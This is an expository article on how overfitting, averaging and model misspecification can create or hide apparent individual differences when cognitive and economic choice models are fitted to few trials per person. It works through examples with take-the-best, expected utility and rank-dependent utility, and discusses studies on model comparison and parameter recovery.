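# Overfitting and real individual differences in behavioural models fitted to few observations per person

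## What is a model of one person's behaviour, and how can a good fit mislead?

A behavioural model is a set of equations that links what a person knows when choosing to the choice they make. Psychologists and experimental economists use such models to study how people judge, learn and take risks. They record people's choices in a laboratory or online task, and each recorded choice is one observation, or trial. They then adjust one or more candidate models to fit these choices and compare how closely each model matches them.

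Many researchers compare models separately for each participant, and the same model rarely fits everyone best. When one model best matches Anna's choices and another best matches Ben's, the two may decide in different ways, but the fits alone don't establish this. A model can closely match a short record of ten, thirty or sixty choices without describing how the person decides.

### Strategies and their parameters

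The core of a model is a decision strategy, the procedure by which a person turns the available information into a choice. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, studied some very simple strategies for judging which of two German cities has the larger population. The person knows some yes-or-no facts about the cities, called cues, such as whether each has a team in the top football league. A cue's validity is the proportion of right answers it gives in pairs where only one city has it. Among the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the football cue has a validity of 87 per cent.

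A person using take-the-best looks at the most valid cue first. If only one of the cities has it, the person picks that city and ignores the other cues. If the cue does not separate the cities, the person moves to the next most valid cue, and guesses if no cue separates them. In the original version, someone who has heard of only one of the cities picks that one straight away, but this step does not apply when an experimenter describes both options in full. A person using equal weighting, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein call tallying, counts the cues in favour of each city and picks the city with more.

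The two strategies often agree, but they differ in one of Gigerenzer and Goldstein's examples. City *a* has the most valid cue, while city *b* lacks it but has the second and third. Take-the-best picks *a*. Counting also gives each city a point for being familiar, so it picks *b* by three points to two. A problem like this, where competing models predict different answers, is a diagnostic item. If a person who counts also subtracts a point for every cue that a city is known to lack, the cities tie at one point each and the person has to guess.

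Choices between gambles call for other models, because the person has to weigh the size of a prize against its probability. Under expected utility theory, the standard account in economics, the value of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU = \sum_k p_k\,U(x_k), \qquad U(x) = x^r$$

The exponent *r* is a parameter, a number that the researcher estimates by fitting the model to data. At *r* = 1 the person cares only about the average payoff; below 1 the person is risk averse. In *Behavioral Econometrics for Psychologists*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2007) estimated *r* at 0.776 for a group of university students who each made 60 choices between lotteries. Someone with this value would choose an even chance of 15 dollars or nothing over 5 dollars for certain. The gamble has an expected utility of 4.09, half of the 8.18 for 15 dollars,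 while the certain 5 dollars has a utility of 3.49. Anyone with an *r* below 0.63 would take the 5 dollars.

Rank-dependent utility adds probability weighting to this. The person still adds up utilities, but multiplies them by decision weights, which come from a curve with a parameter γ:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\left[p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\right]^{1/\gamma}}$$

For a gamble with a single prize, the decision weight on the prize is *w*(*p*). When γ is 1, *w*(*p*) equals *p* and the theory reduces to expected utility. When γ is 0.6, a probability of 0.5 counts as about 0.42 and a probability of 0.1 counts as about 0.19, so the person underrates even chances and overrates small ones. A person with *r* = 0.776 and γ = 0.6 now gives the even chance of 15 dollars a utility of only 3.40, and takes the 5 dollars.

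So a single cautious choice fits both theories. Expected utility explains it with a low *r*, and rank-dependent utility with a low γ. A second problem, offering 1 dollar for certain or a 10 per cent chance of 15 dollars, helps tell them apart. The person with γ = 0.6 takes this gamble. Under expected utility, only someone with an *r* above 0.85 would take it, but choosing the sure 5 dollars in the first problem requires an *r* below 0.63. If the person makes no mistakes, choosing the sure 5 dollars in one problem and the long shot in the other is therefore possible under rank-dependent utility but not under expected utility.

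### The choice rule

People do make mistakes, or at least choose differently when they meet the same problem again. A theory that allowed no inconsistency would fail at the first slip. Every model that researchers fit to choices therefore also contains a choice rule, which turns preferences into choice probabilities. A common one is the softmax rule, which Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use in most of their examples. For two options it is

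$$P(\text{risky}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(EU_{\text{risky}} - EU_{\text{safe}})}}$$

At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the better option more reliably. With *r* = 0.776, the even chance of 15 dollars is better than the sure 5 dollars by 0.60 units of utility. A person with β = 1 then takes the gamble 65 per cent of the time, and a person with β = 3 takes it 86 per cent of the time. Andersen and colleagues instead divide the difference in utility by a noise parameter and pass the result through a normal curve, which has a similar effect.

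Strategies like take-the-best pick an option but give no measure of how much better it is, so researchers usually give them a constant error rate, the probability that a person using the strategy makes a choice it does not predict. The definition of this rate varies between studies. In Wilson and Collins's learning model, the person abandons the rule with probability ε and then chooses at random between two options. Half of those random choices match the rule anyway, so the error rate as defined here is ε/2.

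The choice rule can decide the substantive question. When Andersen and colleagues fitted rank-dependent utility with a noise parameter, they estimated γ at 0.986 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.971 to 1.002), which implies almost no probability weighting. When they fitted the same choices without the noise parameter, γ fell to 0.93 and the interval, 0.88 to 0.97, no longer included 1, the value that means no weighting. Drichoutis and Lusk crossed three choice rules with expected utility, rank-dependent utility and a mixture of the two, and also found that the conclusions changed drastically with the choice rule.

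### Likelihood and fitting

Once a model has a choice rule, it assigns a probability to every choice the person made. To fit the model to one person, the researcher picks trial values for the parameters, say *r* = 0.8 and β = 2. For each problem, the computer calculates the utilities, their difference, and the probability of the option the person chose. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, which is the probability that the model, with those parameter values, assigns to the observed data. The computer repeats this with other values and keeps the ones that make the likelihood largest, a method called maximum likelihood.

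The product of many probabilities is a tiny number, so in practice researchers add up logarithms instead:

$$\ln L(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(c_t \mid \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and $c_t$ for the choice on trial *t*. The log-likelihood is zero if the model assigned probability 1 to every choice the person made, and negative otherwise. Each random guess between two options lowers it by 0.69. For a strategy with a constant error rate, the best-fitting rate can be found without a search. If take-the-best matches 8 of Anna's 10 choices, the maximum-likelihood error rate is 0.2. The likelihood of more elaborate models can have several peaks, and a search may stop at a low one, so Wilson and Collins advise starting it from many different points.

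### How a better fit can be a worse description

Maximum likelihood finds the parameter values that make a person's recorded choices most probable, so it fits chance variation in those choices as well as the person's habits. For example, a person who faces the same problem ten times, and takes the risky option with a true probability of 0.5 each time, might happen to take it seven times. The fitted probability is then 0.7, with a log-likelihood of 7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3 = −6.11. The true probability fits worse, with a log-likelihood of 10 ln 0.5 = −6.93.

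If the same person makes ten new choices, on average five will be risky. The fitted model's expected log-likelihood on these choices is therefore 5 ln 0.7 + 5 ln 0.3 = −7.80, while the true model's is still −6.93. The fitted model did better than the true one by 0.82 on the old choices, but on average it does worse by 0.87 on the new ones.

More parameters make this worse. Suppose four of the seven risky choices came in the first five trials and three in the last five. A researcher might then propose that the person grew more cautious, and fit a separate probability to each half.

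| Model | Fitted parameters | Log-likelihood of the ten choices | Expected log-likelihood of ten new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, 0.5 throughout | 0 | −6.93 | −6.93 |
| One probability, 0.7 | 1 | −6.11 | −7.80 |
| First half 0.8, second half 0.6 | 2 | −5.87 | −8.15 |

At the extreme, a model with a separate probability for each of the ten trials reaches the perfect score of zero. But it assigns zero probability to any other sequence, so its expected score on new choices is minus infinity. Overfitting is adjusting a model to accidental features of a sample in this way, which improves fit but worsens prediction.

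Real models are less crude than this but have the same weakness. Expected utility is rank-dependent utility with γ fixed at 1, so with the same choice rule, rank-dependent utility always has at least as high a maximum likelihood for any person. Suppose Ben follows expected utility with an *r* of 0.55, takes the sure 5 dollars, and then by a slip takes the long shot over the sure dollar. Fitting rank-dependent utility to his choices will attribute part of that slip to probability weighting. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, note that more flexible models usually fit better whether or not they match the process that produced the data. The Psychonomic Society's *When EZ does it* describes the same problem in models of quick decisions. The full version of one such model lets three of its processes vary from trial to trial, unlike a simplified version, and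 this added flexibility can fit noise.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to a model's flexibility, which also depends on the form of its equations. Researchers correct the raw fit with criteria that penalise complexity, and these criteria differ in how they measure it.

### Why researchers do not simply fit the average

If ten choices per person are too few, fitting a single model to everybody's choices together would provide plenty of data and reduce overfitting to very little, but the average person it describes may not exist. The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* gives the example of a café where half the customers always order tea and the other half always order coffee. The average order is half tea and half coffee, which nobody prefers. Similarly, if half the people in a group use take-the-best and half use equal weighting, each answer to a diagnostic item gets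 about 50 per cent of the choices, and the group looks as if it were guessing.

An average learning curve can also have a shape that no individual's curve has. The textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* includes a simulation of 100 learners over 120 trials. Each learner stays at chance for a while and then improves along a straight line. They improve at similar speeds but start improving at very different times, so their average is a smooth curve that rises gradually from the first trial. The simulation imitates a 1953 experiment in which Hayes trained rats to tell brightnesses apart, and it produces almost identical curves.

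For decades psychologists accepted this kind of error as a law. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom averaged 15 data sets on practice across participants, and in all 15 a power function described the gain in speed better than an exponential one. In an exponential curve each trial removes a constant share of the remaining improvement, while in a power curve that share shrinks. But averaging people who learn at different constant rates can also make the share shrink. Suppose two learners start with the same gap between their current and best speeds, and in each block of practice one closes half of the remaining gap and the other a tenth. The average gap falls by 30 per cent in the first block. By the eleventh block the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, so the average gap falls by only 10 per cent, even though neither learner's rate has changed. When Heathcote and colleagues fitted participants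 one at a time in 2000, the exponential function fitted better for the majority of them across 17 data sets.

That reversal was also open to the other danger. Evans and colleagues pointed out that the exponential function might have fitted better because it was the more flexible of the two. They reanalysed the same 17 experiments with methods that account for flexibility and estimate everyone's parameters together without averaging the data. In a clear majority of the tasks, the best account was an exponential curve with a delay at the start, a feature that neither of the older candidates included.

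Estes gave a general rule in 1956 for when averaging preserves a curve's shape: each parameter must stand alone or multiply something that depends only on the variable on the horizontal axis. A quadratic curve meets this condition, but an exponential curve doesn't because its rate parameter is in the exponent. The *r* of expected utility is also in an exponent, so a group of people who all follow expected utility with different values of *r* will not, on average, behave like one person with the average *r*.

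A good fit to averaged data also doesn't show that a model describes any individual. *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* shows that two standard models of how people judge similarity and identify objects often fit averaged data excellently even when they fail for every individual subject.

Fitting a model to each person separately has its own drawbacks, and Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of Drawing Inferences about Cognitive Processes from Model Fits*, tried to weigh them against those of averaging. They used recognition and categorisation experiments, and also artificial data with known parameter values. The comparison depended strongly on the complexity of the model and the number of subjects. Only the individual fits gave reasonably accurate parameter values, and for complex models they did so for only some parameters. I read this as somewhat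 unfavourable to both approaches.

### Four explanations for Anna and Ben

Suppose a researcher fits models A and B to each person, and A fits Anna better while B fits Ben better. Several quite different causes, alone or together, could have produced this result.

Anna may check only the most valid cue, while Ben counts cues. This is strategy heterogeneity, in which people use different procedures and no single model form describes them all. Anna and Ben will disagree systematically on diagnostic items for as long as they keep to these strategies.

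Alternatively, Anna and Ben may use the same strategy with different parameter values, which is called parameter heterogeneity. Suppose they both look at three cues, give each a weight, and add up the weights. Ben's weights are 1, 1 and 1, and Anna's are 4, 2 and 1. Anna's first cue outweighs the other two together, and her second outweighs the third, so she makes exactly the choices that take-the-best predicts. Ben makes exactly the choices that equal weighting predicts. A researcher who fits only take-the-best and equal weighting will report two strategies, while one who fits the weighted sum will report one strategy with two sets of weights. More choices of the same kind cannot show which description is right, because both predict the same choice for every pair of options. Evidence about the decision process might, such as whether Anna looks at the remaining cues once the first has distinguished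 the options.

The difference between two people may lie in how noisy their choices are. If Anna and Ben both have an *r* of 0.776, but Anna is consistent (β = 3) and Ben is erratic (β = 1), Anna will choose an even chance of 15 dollars over a sure 5 dollars 86 per cent of the time, and Ben 65 per cent. A researcher who assumes that β is 3 for everyone will estimate Ben's *r* from this problem as about 0.69, which makes him look more risk averse than Anna when he is only less consistent. If the researcher is fitting strategies instead, they all fit about equally badly as a person's error rate approaches one half, and which one fits best is largely a matter of chance.

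Separate fits can also show a difference between two people who are identical. Suppose Anna and Ben both take the risky option with a probability of 0.5, but in ten choices each, Anna happens to take it seven times and Ben three times. Fitted separately, Anna appears to be a risk taker with a probability of 0.7, and Ben appears cautious with a probability of 0.3. The two fits have a combined log-likelihood of −12.22, better than the true model's −13.86. On their next ten choices each, the separate fits have an expected log-likelihood of −15.61, worse than the true model's −13.86.

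## How much apparent diversity can chance alone produce?

Anna and Ben can look different after ten choices each even when they are identical. In a simple case, we can calculate exactly how often this happens.

Suppose everyone in a study uses strategy A, with an error rate of 0.3. Only five of the problems are diagnostic items, on which strategy B predicts the opposite answer. On all the other problems A and B agree, so those problems add the same amount to both scores and cannot affect which strategy fits better. A person looks like a B user after departing from A on at least three of the five items, which has a probability of

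$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{5-k} = 0.1323 + 0.0284 + 0.0024 = 0.1631$$

In a study of 100 people, about 16 will therefore appear to use B, though by chance the number could easily be 10 or 23. A population in which nobody uses B will, on average, produce a result of 84 apparent users of A and 16 of B. About three of the 100 people will even look like convincing users of B, giving B's answer on four or all five of the items.

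| Diagnostic items | Error rate | A users who look like B users | A users who tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 16.3% | none |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5.8% | none |
| 10 | 0.3 | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.6% | 2.6% |

The share of false B users also depends on how researchers handle ties. If they toss a coin for each tied person, the share with ten items and an error rate of 0.3 rises from 4.7 to 9.9 per cent. An error rate of 0.3 is not extreme. A person with β = 1, choosing between an even chance of 15 dollars and a sure 5 dollars, picked the worse option 35 per cent of the time.

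Some people who look like B users may really use B. If a share *s* of the population does so with the same error rate of 0.3, the share who look like B users on five items is 0.163 + 0.674*s*. A finding of 30 per cent apparent B users therefore suggests that about 20 per cent are real. But it does not show which people they are, because only 56 per cent of those who look like B users really use B, and the rest are A users who made three or more errors.

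### More candidates, more false winners

Researchers usually compare more than two models, and each added model is another that could score best by chance. Because the scores are noisy, the top model may have a high true score, or noise may have raised its score.

Suppose again that everyone uses A with an error rate of 0.3, but A now has several rivals. Each rival disagrees with A on a separate set of five items and agrees with it on all the others. A fits a person best only if that person makes at most two errors in each set. The probability of this is 0.837 with one rival, 0.837² with two, and so on.

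| Rivals to the true strategy | People for whom some rival fits best | People for whom some rival beats A by at least 4 items to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 30.0% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 50.9% | 11.8% |
| 9 | 79.9% | 24.5% |
| 22 | 98.0% | 49.7% |

With 22 rivals, almost nobody appears to use the true strategy, even though everybody does, and for half the people a rival seems clearly better. In practice, rivals disagree with the true strategy on many of the same items, so these errors would still become more common as rivals are added, but more slowly. Methods that report probabilities instead of a single winner are affected too. *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (2019) describes "model dilution", in which the probability assigned to each model, including the true or best one, falls as the set of candidates grows.

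Counting winners is nevertheless common. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) fits several variants of a model to each child and counts the children for whom each variant has the highest likelihood. It also compares the variants' average fit across all the children, which depends much less on one child's lucky choices. *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (2025) groups participants by the variant that fits them best after a penalty for extra parameters. A plain learning model fit best for about 30 per cent of people and the extended variants for about 70 per cent, and the researchers concluded that "not everyone used the same cognitive mechanisms". The groups also earned different scores, which is some further evidence, but the scores come from the same task as the fits, so a lucky run of choices could affect both.

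Chance can produce apparent diversity even with only two models and problems that experts designed to separate them. In *The statistical power of individual-level risk preference estimation*, Monroe (2020) simulated people who followed either expected utility or rank-dependent utility on two existing sets of lottery problems, then classified each person from their choices. In the supplement, Monroe used a test that should mistake an expected-utility user for a rank-dependent one only 5 per cent of the time. The actual rate was generally above 5 per cent and often above 10 per cent.

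Choice errors can look like probability weighting, as Ben's mistake on the long shot did. In an earlier study, *Stochastic Models in Experimental Economics*, Monroe (2018) simulated 500,000 people and found that this misclassification increases with the noise in their choices. Errors can also hide real weighting. For most of the parameter values in that simulation, a rank-dependent user had less than a 50% chance of being classified correctly. So a study that counts which model fits each person best can count some people as rank-dependent by mistake and miss many who really are.

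Piray has argued that many published model comparisons have too little statistical power, meaning too small a chance of picking out the right model. The commentary *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection* objects that some of Piray's assumptions are too pessimistic and others too optimistic.

### Twenty-three models and 300 people

In *To each their own theory*, Peterson, Mancoridis and Griffiths (2023) counted how many people each theory of risky choice described best. They wanted to know whether entirely different theories might describe different people, since most earlier work had given everyone the same theory with different parameter values.

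The comparison covered 23 models. Some assumed that people maximise average winnings or expected utility. Prospect theory and its relatives added distorted probabilities. Others penalised gambles for the spread of their outcomes, or assumed that people anticipate regret or disappointment. Seven were simple heuristics, such as choosing the gamble with the best possible prize. The most flexible model was the Mixture of Theories, a version of prospect theory that blends two utility curves and two probability curves in proportions that depend on the problem.

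The data came from 300 people on an online platform. Each answered 60 problems five times, for 300 choices in total, and saw an outcome after every choice. Each person's 60 problems were drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, so different people faced different sets. The researchers fitted each model to each person by minimising the squared difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the person's actual choices. They scored the models by ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the choices tests a model fitted to the other nine tenths.

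Nearly every model was best for someone, but the number of people ranged from fewer than 10 to almost 60 per model. The Mixture of Theories, prospect theory and regret theory were best for the most people, and the heuristics for the fewest. Ranking the models by average error across everyone gave a somewhat different order, so a model could predict most people tolerably and still be the best for few of them.

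Cross-validation protected the study against overfitting, since a model that fits noise in nine tenths of the choices gains nothing from it when predicting the remaining tenth. But the choices in that tenth are noisy too, a problem that *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) raises for all models of risky choice.

Even with 300 choices from one person, chance can make a wrong model fit better than the right one. Suppose Anna takes the gamble with a probability of 0.7 in every problem, and one model correctly predicts 0.7 while another predicts 0.75. The wrong model has the lower squared error whenever she gambles at least 218 times out of 300, which happens 17 per cent of the time. That is the probability for a single wrong model, and Peterson and colleagues compared 23 models. They also increased the role of chance by trying ten step sizes for each fit and using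 cross-validation to choose among them. Each model's score for a person was therefore apparently already the best of ten.

#### What changed when the models had a head start

Peterson and colleagues worried that 300 choices might not be enough to fit the more complicated models. So in another analysis they first fitted every model to the average choices of other people on 10,000 problems, then adjusted it to each individual. Prediction errors fell or stayed about the same, and a few models came out best for a larger share of people.

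The researchers suggested that some models, such as regret theory, need more data about a person than others, such as prospect theory. If so, some people's best-fitting model in the original analysis depended on how well the search coped with a short record, not on how those people made decisions. One would expect the best-fitting models to concentrate on fewer theories if better estimates removed some of the false diversity. The concentration doesn't prove this, because starting everyone from the average person may also have hidden some real differences. Plenty of diversity remained.

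#### The check on shared problems

Since each person had a different set of problems, regret theory might have fitted Ben best only because he drew problems that suit it. To test this, Peterson and colleagues took the 1,000 pairs of people whose problem sets overlapped most. If the problems determined which model fitted best, these pairs should often have had the same best model. They did in 11.5 per cent of cases.

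For comparison, the researchers calculated how often two people would match if the problems made no difference. If a model wins for a share $s_k$ of the people, two people drawn at random both have it with probability $s_k^2$, so the chance of any match is

$$\sum_k s_k^2 = 0.111$$

Nine equally popular models would give 11.1 per cent. The observed 11.5 per cent is so close that the problem sets are very unlikely to be the main reason particular models won. However, no pair shared more than 25 of the 60 problems, and a weak influence could have gone unnoticed.

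However, the result is equally consistent with two opposite accounts. Pairs will match 11.1 per cent of the time if each person has a lasting strategy unrelated to the problems he or she drew, or if chance picks each person's winner, with the Mixture of Theories the most likely pick. Because the check compares different people, such as Anna and Ben, it cannot show whether Anna's winner is reproducible. That requires comparing Anna with herself, for instance between two halves of her choices.

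#### Could the winners be noise?

Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the ranking may be due to noise. But they argue that if it were, the best-performing models would be very similar, and only chance would separate them. They think it more likely that some people really worry more about regret, because regret theory, prospect theory and the Mixture of Theories are relatively different.

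I don't think this answer works. Chance decides between two models when they are about equally accurate for a person, even if the models are not alike. Suppose Anna still gambles with a probability of 0.7, and one model predicts 0.65 and another 0.75. Each time she gambles, the second model's squared error is lower by 0.06. Each time she declines, the first model's is lower by 0.14. Over 300 choices, the expected advantages total 12.6 for each model, so chance decides which one wins. If both predictions were further from 0.7, by equal amounts, chance would still decide, and the winner's typical margin would be larger. Two of the three models are also closer than this answer implies, since the researchers themselves note that prospect theory is a special case of the Mixture of Theories.

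Noise could also explain why some models are selected for more people than others, because it need not affect all models equally. *Model recovery analysis in the noise-amplitude grid space* illustrates this with model recovery, which means simulating data from each candidate model and checking how often the selection method picks the right one. Selection was perfect when the signal was strong, but increasingly favoured particular models as the noise grew.

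A more direct test would be to simulate 300 people who all follow the Mixture of Theories, each with their own parameter values, run the same procedure on them, and count how many each theory predicts best. If the simulated results were as varied as the real ones, the real results would not be evidence that people use different strategies. Peterson and colleagues did not do this, but they recommended fitting the theories repeatedly to different subsets of each person's choices and collecting more choices per person. Their study shows that no single theory among the 23 predicts most people best, but not how many of the 300 would be best predicted by the same theory in a new session.

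### When the true model is not among the candidates

So far, the candidate models have included the strategy that people really used. In practice they often don't, and fitting may then assign different wrong models to people who all use the same strategy.

Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, simulated 1,000 people who all used the same rule. Each simulated person went through the cues in order, chose the first option to collect three points in its favour, and guessed if neither did. Each answered 30 problems of each of three types, with an error rate of 10 per cent. The candidate strategies for classifying them were take-the-best, equal weighting and weighted adding, which adds up the cues after weighting each by its validity. The method classified 43.2 per cent of the people as weighted adders and 41.8 per cent as take-the-best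 users, and left the other 15 per cent unclassified.

On two of the three problem types, the three-point rule gives the same answer as both take-the-best and weighted adding. On the third, one option has only the most valid cue and the other has the next two. Take-the-best picks the first option, weighted adding picks the second, and a person using the three-point rule guesses. The strategy assigned to that person therefore depends on which option they happen to pick more often in 30 guesses.

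The evidence for these false strategies also looked strong. Moshagen and Hilbig measured it with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another, averaged over each model's prior parameter values. In over 99 per cent of the data sets, the Bayes factor for the best strategy over the runner-up was more than 3, a conventional threshold for positive evidence. Suppose someone's guesses on 30 problems match one strategy 16 times and the other 14 times, and the person also slips on 6 of the other 60 problems. The two strategies then get 20 and 22 of the 90 choices wrong, which by the usual approximation gives a Bayes factor of about 11. The two strategies fit equally well only if the guesses split evenly, which happens 14 per cent of the time and probably accounts for most of the unclassified people.

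More choices would not solve this problem. With 300 problems of each type, the people would still split about equally between the two wrong strategies, with fewer ties and typically larger Bayes factors.

Moshagen and Hilbig propose checking whether a strategy fits at all before asking whether it fits better than its rivals. Each candidate strategy implies that a person's error rate is the same on every type of problem. A person with the three-point rule departs from take-the-best about 10 per cent of the time on two types and 50 per cent on the other, so take-the-best should fail the check. With this test added, the method correctly assigned no strategy to 95.5 per cent of these people. It also assigned no strategy to between 5.7 and 10.3 per cent of the simulated people who did use one of the candidates.

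#### A false effect in real data

*Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav, 2026) shows how a wrong model can mislead researchers working with real people. It reanalyses an experiment by Vassena and colleagues in which 22 people had 750 milliseconds to choose between two pairs of pictures with known money values. Vassena and colleagues had used a drift diffusion model, which describes a quick decision as a build-up of noisy evidence that stops at a threshold. They found lower thresholds for hard choices than for easy ones, and concluded that people lower their threshold when a choice is hard to answer in time.

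Their model assumed that the threshold stays constant during a choice and that both pictures in a pair count equally. But their regressions had shown that the more valuable picture counted about five times as much. Ritz and colleagues gave the pictures separate weights, added the total value on offer, and let the threshold fall as the deadline approached. The new model matched the response times far better, and the effect disappeared; if anything, hard choices now had higher thresholds.

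They then simulated choices from a different kind of model, in which each option gathers its own evidence and the threshold doesn't depend on the values on offer. When they fitted a drift diffusion model with a constant threshold to these choices, they again estimated lower thresholds for hard choices, even though the simulation contained no such effect.

Ritz and colleagues provide evidence about false effects in a group, but they did not show that different wrong models are selected for different people. Their result would extend to false differences between people only if the process that the model leaves out varied from person to person.

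In *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, the researchers simulated two groups of learners who differed in how fast they forgot what they had learned, and fitted a learning model without forgetting to each person. They then estimated how strongly the brain responds to the gap between expected and actual reward. The group that forgot less falsely appeared to have the stronger response. People with depression tend to forget more, so an artefact like this could be mistaken for a weakened response to reward. Schaaf, Miletić and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of individual differences in computational neuroscience using a latent input approach*, ran similar simulations and found that comparing models can reveal some of these omissions but not others, such as differences in how sensitive people are to outcomes.

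#### The choice rule and the fitting method

A model can also describe preferences correctly but get the choice rule wrong. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) shows that noise in a person's preferences and responses can make someone who chooses by average payoff look systematically risk averse or risk seeking, much as Ben looked more cautious than Anna when he was only less consistent.

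*Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) fitted five models of risky choice to each participant, and none clearly outperformed the others. The paper's own model performed best for the most people when the amount of noise could vary, but a model called contextual utility did so when the noise was held constant. Three participants always chose the less risky lottery, and took the smaller sum even when both options were certain. The models could match these people perfectly by describing them as extreme lovers of risk who always pick the opposite of what they prefer.

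The estimation method can also favour the wrong model. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) compared a model in which people give personal weights to shared considerations with a model that allows a different type of individual difference. The second model predicted the real participants better by 0.018. But it also did better, by 0.015, on simulated people who differed only in their weights, because the shortcut used to estimate each person's parameters worked badly for the personal-weights model. A direct search reduced this false advantage to 0.003. The simulated people were as inconsistent as the real ones, whose two halves of the data correlated at only 0.22. The researchers concluded that they could not tell which type of difference had produced their result.

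## How many choices per person are enough?

False winners become rarer as each person makes more choices, but no single number of choices works for every experiment. The number needed depends on how noisy people's choices are, how much people differ, which models are being compared and which problems people face. Researchers can work out the number for a particular experiment in advance by simulating people with known parameters or strategies, running the planned analysis on the simulated choices, and counting the mistakes.

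### Does the fit return the right numbers?

Parameter recovery means simulating data from known parameter values and checking whether fitting returns them. Suppose a researcher plans to give each person 60 choices between lotteries and estimate *r*, the curvature of utility, and β, the consistency of choice. The researcher first makes up 1,000 people, each with their own *r* and β, and simulates their choices by drawing each one with the probability the model gives. The researcher then fits the model to each person's 60 simulated choices and plots the 1,000 fitted values of *r* against the true ones. Wilson and Collins look for a tight correlation with no bias. A weak correlation suggests a bug in the code, which in their experience is fairly likely, or an experiment that is underpowered for the model.

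In the simplest case the correlation follows from a formula. Let the only parameter be the probability *p* that a person takes the risky option, and let σ be the standard deviation of *p* across people. With *n* choices per person, the correlation between true and fitted values is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \overline{p(1-p)}/n}}$$

where the bar means an average over people. If *p* averages 0.5, the correlations are:

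| Choices per person | People differ a lot (σ = 0.15) | People differ a little (σ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Thirty choices per person recover the differences between people better in the varied group than 100 do in the uniform group. A researcher can therefore make recovery look good by simulating people who differ more than real people do. Wilson and Collins advise matching the simulated range to the values found in real participants or earlier studies. They suggest using as wide a range as possible only for a completely new model.

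Some values cannot be estimated precisely even when the range is sensible. Anna, with *r* = 0.776, prefers an even chance of 15 dollars to a sure 5 dollars by 0.60 units of utility. If her β is 10, she picks the worse option about once in 400 such choices, and if it is 20, practically never. Sixty such choices will usually look the same either way, so the fit cannot reliably distinguish the two values. This matters little if the researcher only wants to know whether Anna is very consistent.

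Two parameters can also be hard to estimate separately. If the simulated values of *r* and β are unrelated but the fitted values are correlated, a researcher who found the same correlation in real people might mistake it for a link between personality traits. *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models* (Ofir and Landau, 2025) describes a severe case of this problem. Participants learned an interval of 0.4 seconds and then judged whether other intervals, between 0.1 and 0.7 seconds, were the same length. Two older models of this task attribute errors partly to a noisy memory of the 0.4 seconds and partly to a shifting standard for what counts as "the same". When Ofir and Landau simulated 5,000 people from each model, with 225 trials per person, the fits could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of noise.

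Their own model's parameters recovered well, except for the longest interval that a person still accepts as the same. Its fitted values were too high above about 0.8 seconds, because no interval in the experiment was long enough to test them.

Beeckmans, Huycke and colleagues (2023) argue in *How much data do we need to estimate computational models of decision-making?* that aiming for a high correlation can lead to samples that are too small or needlessly large, depending on the research question. Their planning program, COMPASS, calculates a study's statistical power from the planned number of people and trials. It does this for a standard learning model in which people adjust their expectations after each surprise. In their simulations, having many trials per person mattered more for high power than having many people.

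### A hundred choices to fit, fifty to predict

Economists usually estimate someone's attitude to risk because they hope to predict what the person will do elsewhere, such as when bidding in an auction or investing. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox asked how well they could make such predictions from 100 choices.

Wilcox used a well-known experiment by Hey and Orme, in which people chose between lotteries over four equally spaced sums of money, labelled here 0, 1, 2 and 3. Some groups of problems used only 0, 1 and 2, some 0, 1 and 3, and some 1, 2 and 3. The task was to fit expected utility to each person's 100 choices in the first two groups and predict their 50 choices in the third. The probabilities were the same in every group, so only the sums differed.

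When a model predicts real people's choices badly, the model itself may be wrong. Wilcox therefore also simulated 6,800 people, in 100 data sets of 68, who all followed expected utility with fixed parameters. He drew their parameters from a distribution he had estimated from Hey and Orme's real participants. He then fitted the same model that had produced the choices, so a wrong model could not explain bad predictions.

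One of the things he tried to predict was how often each person would choose the safer lottery in the 50 new problems.

| What the prediction uses | Correlation, simulated people | Variance explained, simulated people | Correlation, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| True choice probabilities | 0.82 | 67% | unknown |
| Share of safe choices in the first 100 problems | 0.48 | 23% | 0.46 |
| Choice probabilities from the fitted model | 0.27 | 7% | 0.17 |

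Even the true probabilities do not explain everything, because 50 choices are a noisy sample. But fitting the correct model to 100 choices lost about nine tenths of what could be explained. Counting how often the person had chosen the safe option, without a model, did much better. The two methods ranked the same way in the real data, with correlations well inside the simulated range.

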